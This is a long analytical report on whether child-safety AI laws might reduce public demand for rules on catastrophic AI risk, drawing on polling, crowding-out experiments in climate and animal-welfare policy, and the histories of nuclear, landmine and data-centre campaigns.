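| August 2025, Raine | More risks than benefits, UK: 48% in October 2023, 52% in June 2026 (King's College London) | The Setzer case, Anthropic's decision to restrict its Claude Mythos model |

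None of these polls included a question about catastrophe, so they give only indirect evidence of how a peak in attention to child safety affects concern about it. The large rise around April 2023 coincided with a major advance in AI and the most intense warnings about extinction so far, so nobody could isolate the effect of one man's death. The Setzer case gives a slightly better test, because general concern was no higher the following June, although it could have risen briefly before then.

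The Raine case falls within a period of more than two and a half years, and the figures are for Britain, although Raine was American. The later reading also followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that it would restrict access to Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. News like this could make people more afraid of catastrophe, and might hide any fall in that fear caused by the child-safety coverage.

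Executives' warnings also make it hard to tell what caused a change in public concern. They often appear when AI is already in the news, because journalists ask for comment and companies respond to pressure. If concern about extinction rose in the weeks after a teenager's death, an interview with the head of an AI company might have caused some of the rise, and researchers could not separate the two effects using a monthly poll.

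The effect of the Hugging Face attack is just as uncertain. Quinnipiac reported in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The AI Policy Institute had recorded its 84% agreement about loss of control in June, the month before the attack became public. The two questions are too different to show whether concern rose or fell between those dates, but the June result shows that concern was already widespread, which left limited room for an increase. Gallup's poll is more informative about salience. Whatever attention the attack drew, only 1% of respondents named technology as the country's main problem by autumn.

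Better evidence would come from surveys that were already under way when news broke, because researchers could compare people interviewed just before an event with those interviewed just after it. The two groups answer the same questions only days apart, so other news has little time to affect the results. Civiqs collects answers continuously and would suit this well, but its published report covers April to August 2025 and ends just after the Raine coverage began.

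Ipsos may already have the data to test whether people became more nervous about AI after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023. *AI is making the world more nervous* reports that Ipsos interviewed 22,816 people in 31 countries between 26 May and 9 June that year. If the interview dates are on file, researchers could compare answers from just before and just after the statement. They could not use the survey to measure how long any increase lasted. A similar test of a child-safety peak would require a survey that was already asking about catastrophe before anyone knew the news was coming.

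## How a new law changes demand for further rules

News about AI covers new laws as well as new harms. If the complacency hypothesis is right, a campaign that wins a child-safety law could leave voters more worried about AI but less interested in rules to prevent catastrophes.

### The public as a thermostat

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. Someone who wants a room at 20 degrees will ask for more heat while it is at 16 and stop asking when it reaches 20, although they like warmth as much as before. Wlezien argued that voters respond to policy in the same way:

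R = P* − P

P* is how much policy people want, P is how much they think they already have, and R is their demand for more. If the government raises defence spending and people's preferred level stays the same, R falls, and fewer people tell pollsters they want a further increase. Political scientists call this a thermostatic response.

Voters can respond only to policy changes they know about. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports work by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, who found that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good idea of which way national policy is moving. The whole public responds, not just its best-informed members. A child-safety law that passes with little coverage should therefore barely change demand for other rules.

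The model may not fit AI well. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* argues that the model applies to issues that divide the political parties. On other issues, opinion does not react when a new party takes power, because people expect much the same policy from either side. AI has not yet strongly divided voters by party, so demand for AI rules may not change much after an election. But a well-publicised AI law could reduce demand for further rules, whichever party passed it.

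### One law and two problems

Wlezien's equation covers one kind of policy at a time. A simple extension can illustrate how a child-safety law might affect demand for rules on catastrophic risk:

R = (P* + g) − (P + sΔ)

R, P* and P refer to rules on catastrophic risk, on a scale from 0 to 100. Δ is how big a step people think the child-safety law is. They credit a share s of that step to catastrophic risk, so s is 0 for someone who thinks the law only protects children and 1 for someone who thinks it deals with catastrophe just as much. The term g is any rise the campaign caused in the preferred level of catastrophic-risk rules, perhaps because parents learned how little control companies have over their chatbots.

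Suppose that P* is 70 and P is 30, so demand before the law is 40. If Δ is 15 and s is 0.2, people think the law has provided 3 points of protection against catastrophe. If the campaign also raised the preferred level by 5 points, demand becomes 75 − 33 = 42, slightly higher than before. Without that rise, demand falls to 70 − 33 = 37. Demand stays the same when g = sΔ, which here is a 3-point rise in the preferred level.

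The table gives demand after the law for other values of s and g. All the numbers are invented.

| Share credited to catastrophic risk (s) | g = 0 | g = 5 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 42 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

The equation does not include what the law actually does, so a weak law with an impressive name can reduce demand more than a strong one that nobody has heard of. Campaigners raise both Δ and s if they celebrate a law by telling supporters that the state has finally made AI safe.

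A campaign's effect on preferences may fade while people still believe the law protects them. If g starts at 5 and halves every eight weeks, it falls below the break-even value of 3 after about six weeks. Demand is then lower than before the campaign, and after half a year it is about 37.5. If people forget the law as quickly as they forget the campaign, demand stays above 40 and slowly falls back to it. These two outcomes would look the same in a poll taken the week the law was signed.

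Either term can be negative. A campaign that dismisses extinction as science fiction could lower the preferred level, making g negative. The term s would be negative if people learned from the debate over the law how little regulation exists. For example, someone who had assumed that the government tests powerful AI systems before release might learn from coverage of a chatbot bill that the government does not, and would then want more rules on catastrophic risk than before.

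### A green default and a carbon tax

A small measure may lower support for a larger one, an effect known as crowding-out. The best experiments on this come from climate policy, and David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six of them in 2019. The larger measure was usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Under the smaller one, electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable energy by default but let them opt out. Such a policy, which steers people without forbidding anything or charging them, is called a "nudge".

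Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could introduce the tax or do nothing, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Anyone who chose both counted as a supporter of the tax, so offering the nudge did not necessarily reduce support for the tax. In later experiments, everyone decided on both measures, and the researchers varied which came first.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone or decided first | Support with the nudge available or decided first |
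|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, green nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, retirement-savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge decided before the tax | 61% | 43% |
| The same, public-policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment, nudge decided first | 70% | 60% |
| The same, after reading that the nudge does little | 70% | 72% |
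| The same, after reading that the tax could replace other taxes | 70% | 73% |

The two repeats and the 60% in the final experiment were not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but all the results with a green nudge and no extra information were in the same direction. Across the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37. Psychologists write this measure as *d* and conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

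The retirement-savings result is the most useful for AI. A nudge about pensions did nothing about the climate, so its s in the extended equation is 0 and it did not reduce support for a carbon tax. Whether a child-safety law crowds out rules on catastrophic risk may therefore depend on whether voters think of "AI" as one problem or several. Legislators and journalists who describe a chatbot law as "AI regulation" encourage voters to think of it as one problem.

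Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem without paying for it. Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although it would have done much less. Telling participants how little the nudge would do restored support for the tax and barely changed support for the nudge (79%, compared with 82% among those who weren't told). If the same is true of AI, campaigners could say that a child-safety law does nothing about loss of control and still keep support for the law.

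Support for a temporary ban fell similarly when the AI Policy Institute offered safety standards as the alternative. But those voters had to pick one option, and they could sensibly have preferred safety standards, which might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The carbon-tax experiments are better evidence of crowding-out because people could have both measures.

Another possible explanation is single-action bias, the psychologist Elke Weber's term for people's tendency to take one step against a worrying risk and then stop, even when further steps would help, because the first step relieves their worry. If this bias fully explained the results, deciding on the tax first should have reduced support for the nudge, just as deciding on the nudge first reduced support for the tax. But support for the nudge stayed at about 86% in either order.

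Single-action bias could still affect activists. A parent who has spent a year lobbying for a chatbot law may feel relieved when it passes and stop campaigning, as many activists against nuclear weapons did after the partial test-ban treaty of 1963. This differs from a thermostatic response because the worry itself declines, so researchers could distinguish the two by measuring worry as well as demand for further rules.

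The experiments were limited because the decisions were hypothetical and the researchers measured support within minutes. The experiments also concerned a tax that participants would expect to pay, whereas most people would probably expect AI companies to pay for safety testing.

### When people have already done their bit

A larger group of experiments tests whether thinking about their own green behaviour makes people want less from the government. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel reported that it did in Japan, especially among people who had done more to save energy. According to Stanford News (2017), he surveyed about 12,000 people there and asked half of them to complete a checklist of energy-saving actions. That half was about 13 percent less likely to support a higher carbon tax, and more likely to say that individual action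 mattered more than government action.

In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) repeated the test with 3,182 Americans and varied who would pay the tax. When they described it as costing the average consumer about $60 a month, the checklist reduced support slightly (*d* = −0.16). Participants who had ticked off their good deeds were more likely to feel that the tax was unfair because they already did so much. When they said industry would pay, the checklist had no clear effect (*d* = −0.04).

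Among people who had not seen a checklist, describing the cost as falling on industry raised support by 0.98 standard deviations, about six times as much as the checklist lowered it. This suggests that, for AI campaigners, explaining who bears the cost of a rule on catastrophic risk could matter more than whether a child-safety law comes before it.

In a second experiment with 1,599 people, the drop after the checklist was smaller and could have been chance. Sparkman and colleagues also asked some participants to explain how their actions reflected their values, their identity and their views on how people should behave. Support for the tax was 57% in this group, compared with 50% among people who had no checklist and 45% among those who only ticked boxes. The effect of past behaviour on support therefore depended on how people thought about it. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental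 behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly advises campaigners to present small actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change.

Other studies give mixed results:

- Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Reading about the importance of individual action on climate reduced support for climate policy more than support for protecting biodiversity, which again suggests that crowding-out is strongest within a single issue.
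- Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* covers three American surveys in 2021 and 2022. Reminding people of their green behaviour made them more likely to think they had done enough, but no less willing to act collectively. It also increased their support for a carbon tax paid by companies.
- Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, asked some of 125 participants to take up a new green habit for three weeks. They became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, but the habit had little direct effect on their support for climate policies.

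The American surveys show that people can believe they have done enough and still want companies to do more. A poll on complacency that measured only the belief would wrongly suggest that support had fallen.

*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined the available experiments and found that encouraging one green behaviour had almost no average effect on support for policy (*d* = −0.01). This encouragement raised people's intentions to do something else for the environment (*d* = 0.17) but had a tiny negative effect on what they did (*d* = −0.03). *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) covered 38 studies with 26,613 participants and also found little or no effect on other behaviour, but it did not examine policy support.

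The near-zero average is consistent with the carbon-tax nudge experiments because the two sets of studies tested different things. Someone who recycles has made an effort and may feel entitled to rest, but a voter whose state passes a chatbot law has usually made no effort and so is unlikely to feel that way. The nudge experiments resemble an AI law more closely, since in both cases the government acts and the public decides whether to ask for more.

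### What news of welfare reforms does to support for abolition

Animal advocates have argued for decades about whether modest reforms lead to larger ones. Some campaign for companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, while others want to abolish animal farming and fear that such reforms will ease consumers' consciences. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence have the same reason to worry that narrow AI laws will reduce public concern.

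In *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) tested this on 1,520 Americans. They randomly assigned each participant to read about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, the cages still in use, or traffic jams. Participants then answered questions about banning animal farming, factory farming and slaughterhouses, and about more modest reforms.

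People who read about the cage-free promises were slightly more supportive of further reforms than people who read about traffic (*d* = 0.15). Their opposition to animal farming as a whole was not significantly higher (*d* = 0.10). If a child-safety law worked the same way, it would make the next child-safety law a little more popular but do little to increase support for a ban on superintelligence. However, the result for further reforms was only just statistically significant and came from an exploratory analysis rather than a prespecified main test.

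The experiment is more informative about complacency. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on opposition to animal farming ran from a fall of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.35 on a seven-point scale, so a large fall in opposition is unlikely. People who read about the reforms were also less likely than the traffic group to believe that farmed animals are treated well. They had apparently learned about the cages from the article about removing them, which is the case where s is negative.

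Harris and colleagues found signs that the news made people more optimistic about further change and more likely to think that other Americans cared about animals. Both beliefs were associated with stronger opposition to animal farming, although the effects were very small. Passing a law might help an AI campaign by encouraging similar beliefs. For example, someone who thinks the AI industry is too powerful to regulate could change their mind after a state legislature regulates it.

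However, the article about existing cages raised opposition to animal farming by 0.17 standard deviations, slightly more than the article about reforms. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives campaigners no reason to publicise a victory rather than describe the remaining problem.

Other evidence on animal reforms is weaker. Faunalytics' *Impact Of Corporate Commitments On Public Attitudes* analysed public comments on companies' welfare promises and found that almost nobody wrote that the reforms were enough. However, indifference was common, and people who feel satisfied may have no reason to comment. *Welfare Reforms and Meat Consumption* (Krystal C, 2016), written for an animal advocacy group, cites an economist's study of a California ballot measure against cages. News coverage of the measure did not change overall demand for eggs, but more people bought cage-free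 ones. Parents might similarly switch to a chatbot with child protections and give no more thought to the company's larger models.

More troublingly, Harris and colleagues cite evidence that regulating capital punishment in the United States encouraged death sentences, because jurors felt less anxious and less responsible when a legal procedure guided them. An official safety standard for chatbots could similarly reassure people about the companies that meet it. The hen experiment found no such effect, but its participants had read one article about company promises, not lived under a law for years.

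### Laws that create their own supporters

Research on policy feedback, the effect of an existing law on later politics, gives more reason to expect momentum. The political scientist Paul Pierson distinguished two such effects. A law can give people money, jobs or other resources that they then want to defend, and it can change how they understand a problem and what they expect from the government. Suzanne Mettler and Joe Soss developed the second idea in *The Consequences of Public Policy for Democratic Citizenship*, arguing that policies shape what people believe and want, and how they see themselves as citizens. Mettler had earlier found that American veterans who went to college under the G.I. Bill, which paid for their education after the Second World War, became more active in civic and political life.

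A child-safety law could create similar interests. A regulator might hire staff who understand AI to enforce it, and they might discover dangers that the law does not cover. Firms that sell age checks or safety tests would profit from stricter rules. An AI company that has already paid to comply may want its competitors to face the same costs. Parents could come to expect companies to prove a product safe before selling it, and ask why this applies to a homework chatbot but not to the most powerful models. Legislators can also add duties to an existing law more easily than they can pass a new one, as the widening of Britain's Online Safety Act suggests.

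But the benefits of a chatbot law are harder to see than those of the G.I. Bill. Veterans knew what the government had given them, while the parents of a child whom the law protected from harm will never know that it helped. The law may therefore create few committed supporters among the public. Its strongest effects on later politics would then come through regulators, companies and campaign groups, and opinion polls would not measure them.

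The evidence for this theory is also not conclusive. Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, reviewed 65 quantitative studies and found that policies affected political participation more than attitudes. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so it is hard to tell whether a policy changed the public or the public already wanted it.

Larsen defines positive feedback as a policy strengthening support for itself. An agency that protects children from chatbots may win a larger budget for that work and still have no interest in biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Policy feedback helps with catastrophic risk only if the law creates powers or duties that also apply to larger dangers, such as the power to inspect a company's models or a duty to report serious incidents.

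Policy feedback and the thermostatic model can both hold, because they can work at different speeds. Researchers usually study thermostatic responses over the short term and self-reinforcing effects over longer periods. Public demand for further rules could fall in the year after a child-safety law passes, then rise several years later, once a regulator has published its findings. In that case, a campaign group that judged the law by the next year's polls would conclude that it had been a mistake.

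### Testing the effect of an AI law

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI law changes demand for further AI rules. Evidence from other subjects suggests that demand for rules on catastrophic risk is most likely to fall when people hear a lot about the new law, believe it deals with AI in general, and expect further rules to cost them money or deprive them of useful products. Demand is more likely to hold steady or rise when campaigners explain what the law leaves out, companies bear the cost, and the law creates an institution with a reason to look for other dangers.

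An experiment could test part of this quickly. Researchers would tell one group about a real chatbot law, tell a second group about the same law and that it does not cover catastrophic risk, and tell a third group nothing. They would then ask everyone how much regulation of catastrophic risk they think exists (P) and how much they want (P*). If the effect were about as large as the one on support for further animal reforms, the experiment would need about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of 0.10 would require nearly 1,600 per group.

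To compare states with and without a chatbot law over a year or more, researchers would need to begin surveys before legislatures vote. People who learn about an AI law probably follow AI news closely and may already want more regulation than their neighbours, so researchers would have to compare each person's answers before and after the vote. They would also need to record what campaigners did after the vote, since public demand could fall because people felt protected or because campaigners had stopped asking for their support.

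## What happens to a movement after a partial victory

Activists who win a new law may relax as much as the voters who supported it. They can run out of money, take up another cause or decide they have done enough, and then nobody asks for the next law. After the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1963, the American movement against nuclear weapons largely disappeared for about 15 years. After the landmine treaty of 1997, however, many of the same organisations campaigned successfully for treaties on cluster bombs and nuclear weapons.

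### Why some groups close and others find a new goal

In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that discontent does little to explain when movements grow, because plenty of people are unhappy about something at any time. They attributed growth instead to how much money, staff, volunteer time and press coverage organisations can gather to act on that discontent. They called this resource mobilisation. They also distinguished a movement, meaning everyone who would like a certain change, from the organisations that campaign for it.

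On this view, a win weakens an organisation if it cuts off those resources. Donors may think the job is done, and journalists may stop calling, even if the public is as worried as before. But an AI group with a few committed donors could keep its staff for years after most people had lost interest, so the survival of campaign groups would be poor evidence of public concern.

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied which groups win in the first place, using a sample of 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. Single-issue groups won more often than groups with several issues, and groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power hardly ever won. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and argued that most groups that didn't want to remove their opponents eventually got something, whatever their tactics, and often during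 a national crisis.

Gamson's results favour asking for a chatbot law before a ban on superintelligence. AI executives would keep their jobs under such a ban, but they would probably resist it almost as hard as an attempt to remove them, because it would stop them from building what some of them founded their companies to build. But Gamson measured whether groups won, not what their members did next, and a group with a single goal also has the least left to do when it succeeds.

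The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes, was raising money to fight polio when a vaccine proved effective in 1955. David Sills studied the foundation in *The Volunteers* (1957) and expected it to survive, partly because its volunteers valued the organisation itself. In 1958 it began working on birth defects, a change that sociologists call goal succession and that gave its fundraisers and local chapters a new purpose.

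The foundation chose a goal that suited its existing skills and supporters. A child-safety group that wins a chatbot law might likewise turn to social media or phones in schools, which its members already care about. Its success would then do little for work on catastrophic risk, even if the group thrived.

A movement can also survive at a much smaller size, a state Verta Taylor (1989) called abeyance. After American women won a constitutional right to vote in 1920, the mass movement behind it shrank. Taylor studied the women who were still campaigning for equal rights between 1945 and the 1960s, many of them in the National Woman's Party. They were mostly older and well off and recruited few newcomers, but they kept the movement's goals, contacts and experience alive, and some of them helped the much larger women's movement that followed.

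Abeyance is some comfort to campaigners who fear that people will stop coming to meetings after a narrow win, but the interval between the two mass movements lasted about 40 years. ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If it does, a movement that shrank after a child-safety law might not recover in time.

### Fallout in milk and the treaty of 1963

Nuclear tests in the 1950s harmed people far from any war. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how an American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959, strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was appearing in wheat and milk. The body stores strontium much as it stores calcium, so scientists and volunteers in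 St Louis collected thousands of baby teeth to measure how much children had absorbed.

The leading campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), began in 1957. Its first large advertisement warned of "a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed". A later one showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried". SANE thus used a catastrophic frame and a specific-harm frame within a few years of each other, as the Future of Life Institute has done with AI.

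Boyer reports that by late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing. When Gallup asked in the early 1960s whether fear of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans, 30% described a general dread and 11% said it was hard to plan for the future. In 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities.

In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they could still test underground. The US Senate approved the treaty that September. Many people welcomed it as a first step towards eliminating nuclear weapons.

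The next steps did not reduce the arsenals. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, some with weapons 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

Meanwhile the movement collapsed. Hundreds of delegates had attended earlier conventions of the Student Peace Union, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons, and there were fewer novels and films about nuclear war. SANE survived but shifted its focus to the Vietnam War. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons were grouped together as item 9 on a long agenda. In 1969 SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

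### How far public concern fell

Boyer's most striking evidence comes from polls. He writes that 64% of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1965. If these figures were comparable, they would show that the salience of war fell 48 points in six years.

These figures are probably not comparable. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collects Gallup's results on the most important problem facing the country. In nine polls between June and October 1960, all foreign problems together made up 46% to 60% of answers. War alone is unlikely to have reached 64% on the same question a year earlier, especially as only 19% to 31% of Americans in 1959 expected a world war within five years.

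A likely explanation is that Boyer's 1959 and 1965 figures came from different kinds of questions. His footnote cites a volume of Gallup polls and *Hopes and Fears of the American People*, a 1971 book by Albert Cantril and Charles Roll for which, Time reported, Gallup's interviewers collected the data. An earlier Cantril survey, described in World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)*, asked people in 14 countries about their fears for their country's future. If the 64% came from a similar question, Boyer compared what people feared in 1959 with what they considered most urgent in 1965. The same person could easily name war as a fear for the future and prices as today's main problem.

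A fairer starting point is November 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis. In that month's Gallup poll, 24% of answers were about the threat of war, either in general or with Russia. A drop from 24% to 16% is much smaller than Boyer's. This comparison is also rough, because another 31% of answers were simply "Cuba", and many of those people must have been thinking of war.

Smith's tables also include a direct measure of concern, the share of people who expected a world war within five years.

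| Date | Expected a world war within five years | Answers naming a foreign problem as the most important |
|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | 53% | no reading |
| November 1962 | no reading | 72% |
| April 1963 | 24% | no reading |
| *September 1963: Senate approves the treaty* | | |
| June 1964 | no reading | 20% |
| June and August 1965 | 34% | 57% |

The share of Americans who expected a world war had more than halved before the treaty, but was ten percentage points higher two years later. Each survey included more than 3,000 people, so the rise was not due to chance. The Vietnam War may explain it. Whatever the cause, the treaty did not leave Americans convinced that a world war was unlikely.

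The fall in salience is harder to date, because the table has no reading between December 1962 and March 1964. But some of it clearly came before the Senate vote. In Gallup's polls, the share of respondents naming Cuba as the top problem was still above 20% in March 1963, but only 3% by that September.

Later polls show that many Americans still believed in the danger but few paid attention to it. Boyer reports that 2% of respondents to a 1969 Gallup poll mentioned the danger of nuclear war when asked for the two or three most important problems. Yet *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) reports that 43% of Americans surveyed in the spring of 1976 expected the country to fight in a world war within the next ten years. Boyer's witnesses were complaining during the same period that hardly anyone talked about the bomb.

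The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and also found that attitudes were very stable. Over four decades, people thought a nuclear war would be horrific but fairly unlikely, seldom worried about it and took no political action. In Smith's figures, people's expectations vary too much from year to year to be called stable, but the two accounts agree that after 1963 Americans stopped discussing nuclear war and campaigning against it, while many still thought it could happen.

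### Why the campaign faded

Boyer lists five causes. Treaties made the danger look smaller, and the weapons became less visible. Publicity for nuclear power made atomic energy seem more benign. Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, who argued that deterrence meant the weapons would never have to be used. Finally, Vietnam and the new student left drew activists away.

The major escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, nearly a year after the Student Peace Union disbanded, so the war cannot explain the nuclear movement's whole decline. Some activists did turn to Vietnam earlier, including a University of Wisconsin student group founded to oppose nuclear testing, which abruptly dropped the issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about the war. The war explains much better why the nuclear movement did not recover in the later 1960s. SANE's director, Donald Keys, wrote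 that the group would much rather work on disarmament but had no choice while the war went on.

Nuclear power and deterrence theory seem to explain why apathy lasted better than why it began. The nuclear power programme gathered pace only in the mid-1960s, and deterrence got the most publicity later in the decade, so neither could have caused the low attendance at a convention in the spring of 1964.

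The strongest alternative to the treaty as an explanation for the decline in fear is détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow. Mueller compared 160 poll readings from 1947 to 1963 with a measure of how belligerent or conciliatory the front-page news was. Expectations of war rose after hostile news and fell after conciliatory news. On this evidence, fear would have declined after the missile crisis even without a treaty, and Smith's figures suggest that it had already declined by April 1963, before the treaty. But the two causes overlap, because the treaty was itself one of the main pieces of conciliatory news. People who saw governments signing agreements also had a thermostatic reason to demand less further action.

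The treaty caused the disappearance of visible tests, so that disappearance is not a rival explanation. Once the explosions moved underground, parents had much less reason to think about fallout when they poured a glass of milk. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled" and "so we scarcely think of them". Campaigners had used fallout, which people could picture, to draw attention to the danger of nuclear war, which was harder to imagine. When the treaty ended most of the fallout, it also took away their best material for doing so.

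A successful chatbot law could have the same effect. If it prevented suicides, there would be fewer stories about grieving parents, while companies continued to build more powerful systems. But one law is less likely to remove AI from the news, because new AI products keep failing in public, whereas underground tests were easy to ignore.

SANE also caused some of its own problems. In 1960 a senator accused it of harbouring communists, and it responded by barring them from membership. Several directors resigned and the student branch left. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. SANE might therefore have shrunk even if the Senate had rejected the treaty.

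Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, whose marches had drawn as many as 150,000 people, also faded in the mid-1960s. Britain sent no army to Vietnam, but British activists protested against the war too, so the comparison does not rule out Vietnam as a cause. They had also seen their government sign the same treaty and lived through the same détente.

The treaty therefore probably sped up a decline that the end of the missile crisis had already started, and Vietnam prolonged it. This is a weaker claim than the usual one, that a partial victory ended the movement.

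### The Freeze

The movement came back in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine gives three reasons: radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants renewed people's fears, the end of the Vietnam War freed peace groups to return to the subject, and the Cold War grew tense again. From 1980, American groups united behind the Nuclear Freeze, a proposal by the researcher Randall Forsberg that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 a rally in New York drew perhaps a million people.

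Contamination from power plants was a specific harm, and it may have led some people to worry again about the larger danger, as the gateway hypothesis would predict. But relations with Moscow were worsening at the same time, and Mueller's results suggest that this alone would have frightened people.

The Freeze also shows that mobilisation depends little on public opinion. About 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, and Fiske cites research that support had held firm since 1945. If so, the 1963 treaty had not destroyed that support, and Forsberg did not have to create it. She gave people who already agreed with her a simple proposal when the organisations had the capacity to promote it. Even then, most supporters took no action.

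The Freeze campaign won its own partial victory in May 1983, when the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution, but the resolution did not stop any weapons programme. Within a few years the movement had shrunk again, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE. SANE's survival through the quiet years fits Taylor's idea of abeyance, because it gave a later generation of activists an organisation to join.

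According to *Living with the Bomb* (Page and Ogilvie-White, 2020), mass campaigns against nuclear weapons may have helped to start some arms-control talks and strengthened the tradition of not using the weapons, but did disappointingly little to limit the growth of arsenals. A movement can therefore demobilise without having come close to its ultimate goal.

### Three treaties in twenty years

The campaign against landmines is the best-known case of momentum. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They included Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, which had seen what mines did to farmers and children years after a war ended. Governments usually negotiate weapons treaties in forums where any country can block agreement. Canada instead invited willing countries to write a treaty without the rest, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

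Several of the groups used the same method again. They formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003 to campaign against bombs that scatter small explosives over a wide area, many of which fail to explode until someone picks them up. Norway started negotiations among willing governments in 2007, and countries adopted a treaty in 2008. The two campaigns merged their staffs in 2011.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons began in 2007 and took the landmine campaign as its model. Its partners included Norwegian People's Aid and the Dutch peace group PAX, which had both worked on the earlier treaties. Campaigners talked less about military strategy and more about burns, radiation and overwhelmed hospitals. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on these effects in 2013 and 2014, and in July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

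None of the nine nuclear-armed countries joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. A similar treaty on superintelligence could attract more than 100 governments and still bind none of the leading AI companies, most of which are in the United States or China. Supporters of these treaties argue that a ban also puts pressure on countries that refuse to sign. That is plausible for landmines, which many armies could do without, but so far there is little sign of it for nuclear weapons.

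Some of the landmine campaign's gains have not lasted. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they wanted the option of using mines to defend themselves. The professional campaign had survived for more than 30 years, but it did not stop these governments from changing their minds when the threat of invasion seemed greater.

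The later treaties had other causes besides the first one. Israel's use of cluster bombs in Lebanon in 2006 produced new victims and renewed pressure for a ban. The nuclear campaign grew out of an international doctors' organisation founded in 1980, so it owed something to the Freeze generation as well as to the landmine campaign.

The sequence also doesn't show that public concern grew from one treaty to the next. Diplomats and professional campaigners, funded by governments and foundations, did most of the work. They carried contacts and negotiating skills from landmines to nuclear weapons, which is a form of momentum. But the treaties would look the same whether or not the people who signed petitions against landmines in 1997 gave any thought to nuclear weapons in 2017.

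### Opposition to data centres since 2025

American campaigns against data centres are a current test, because local groups have been winning often. The main count comes from Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes and belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026). Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports and describes its newsletter as updates on "political risks", so it has a commercial interest in the subject looking important.

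The number of activist groups opposing data centers has grown quickly. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers about two years, counted at least 142 groups in 24 states. Fortune (2026) reports 396 groups by the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026. Those 833 groups were in 49 states (Data Center Watch, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the first quarter of 2026 had the largest concentration of blocked and delayed projects on record. In the next quarter, local opposition blocked 45 projects worth $68 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

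| Period | Groups at the end | Projects blocked or delayed | Value of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, about two years | at least 142 | not given | $64 billion |
| 2025 | 396 | not given | about $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 833 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 843 | 45 | $68 billion |

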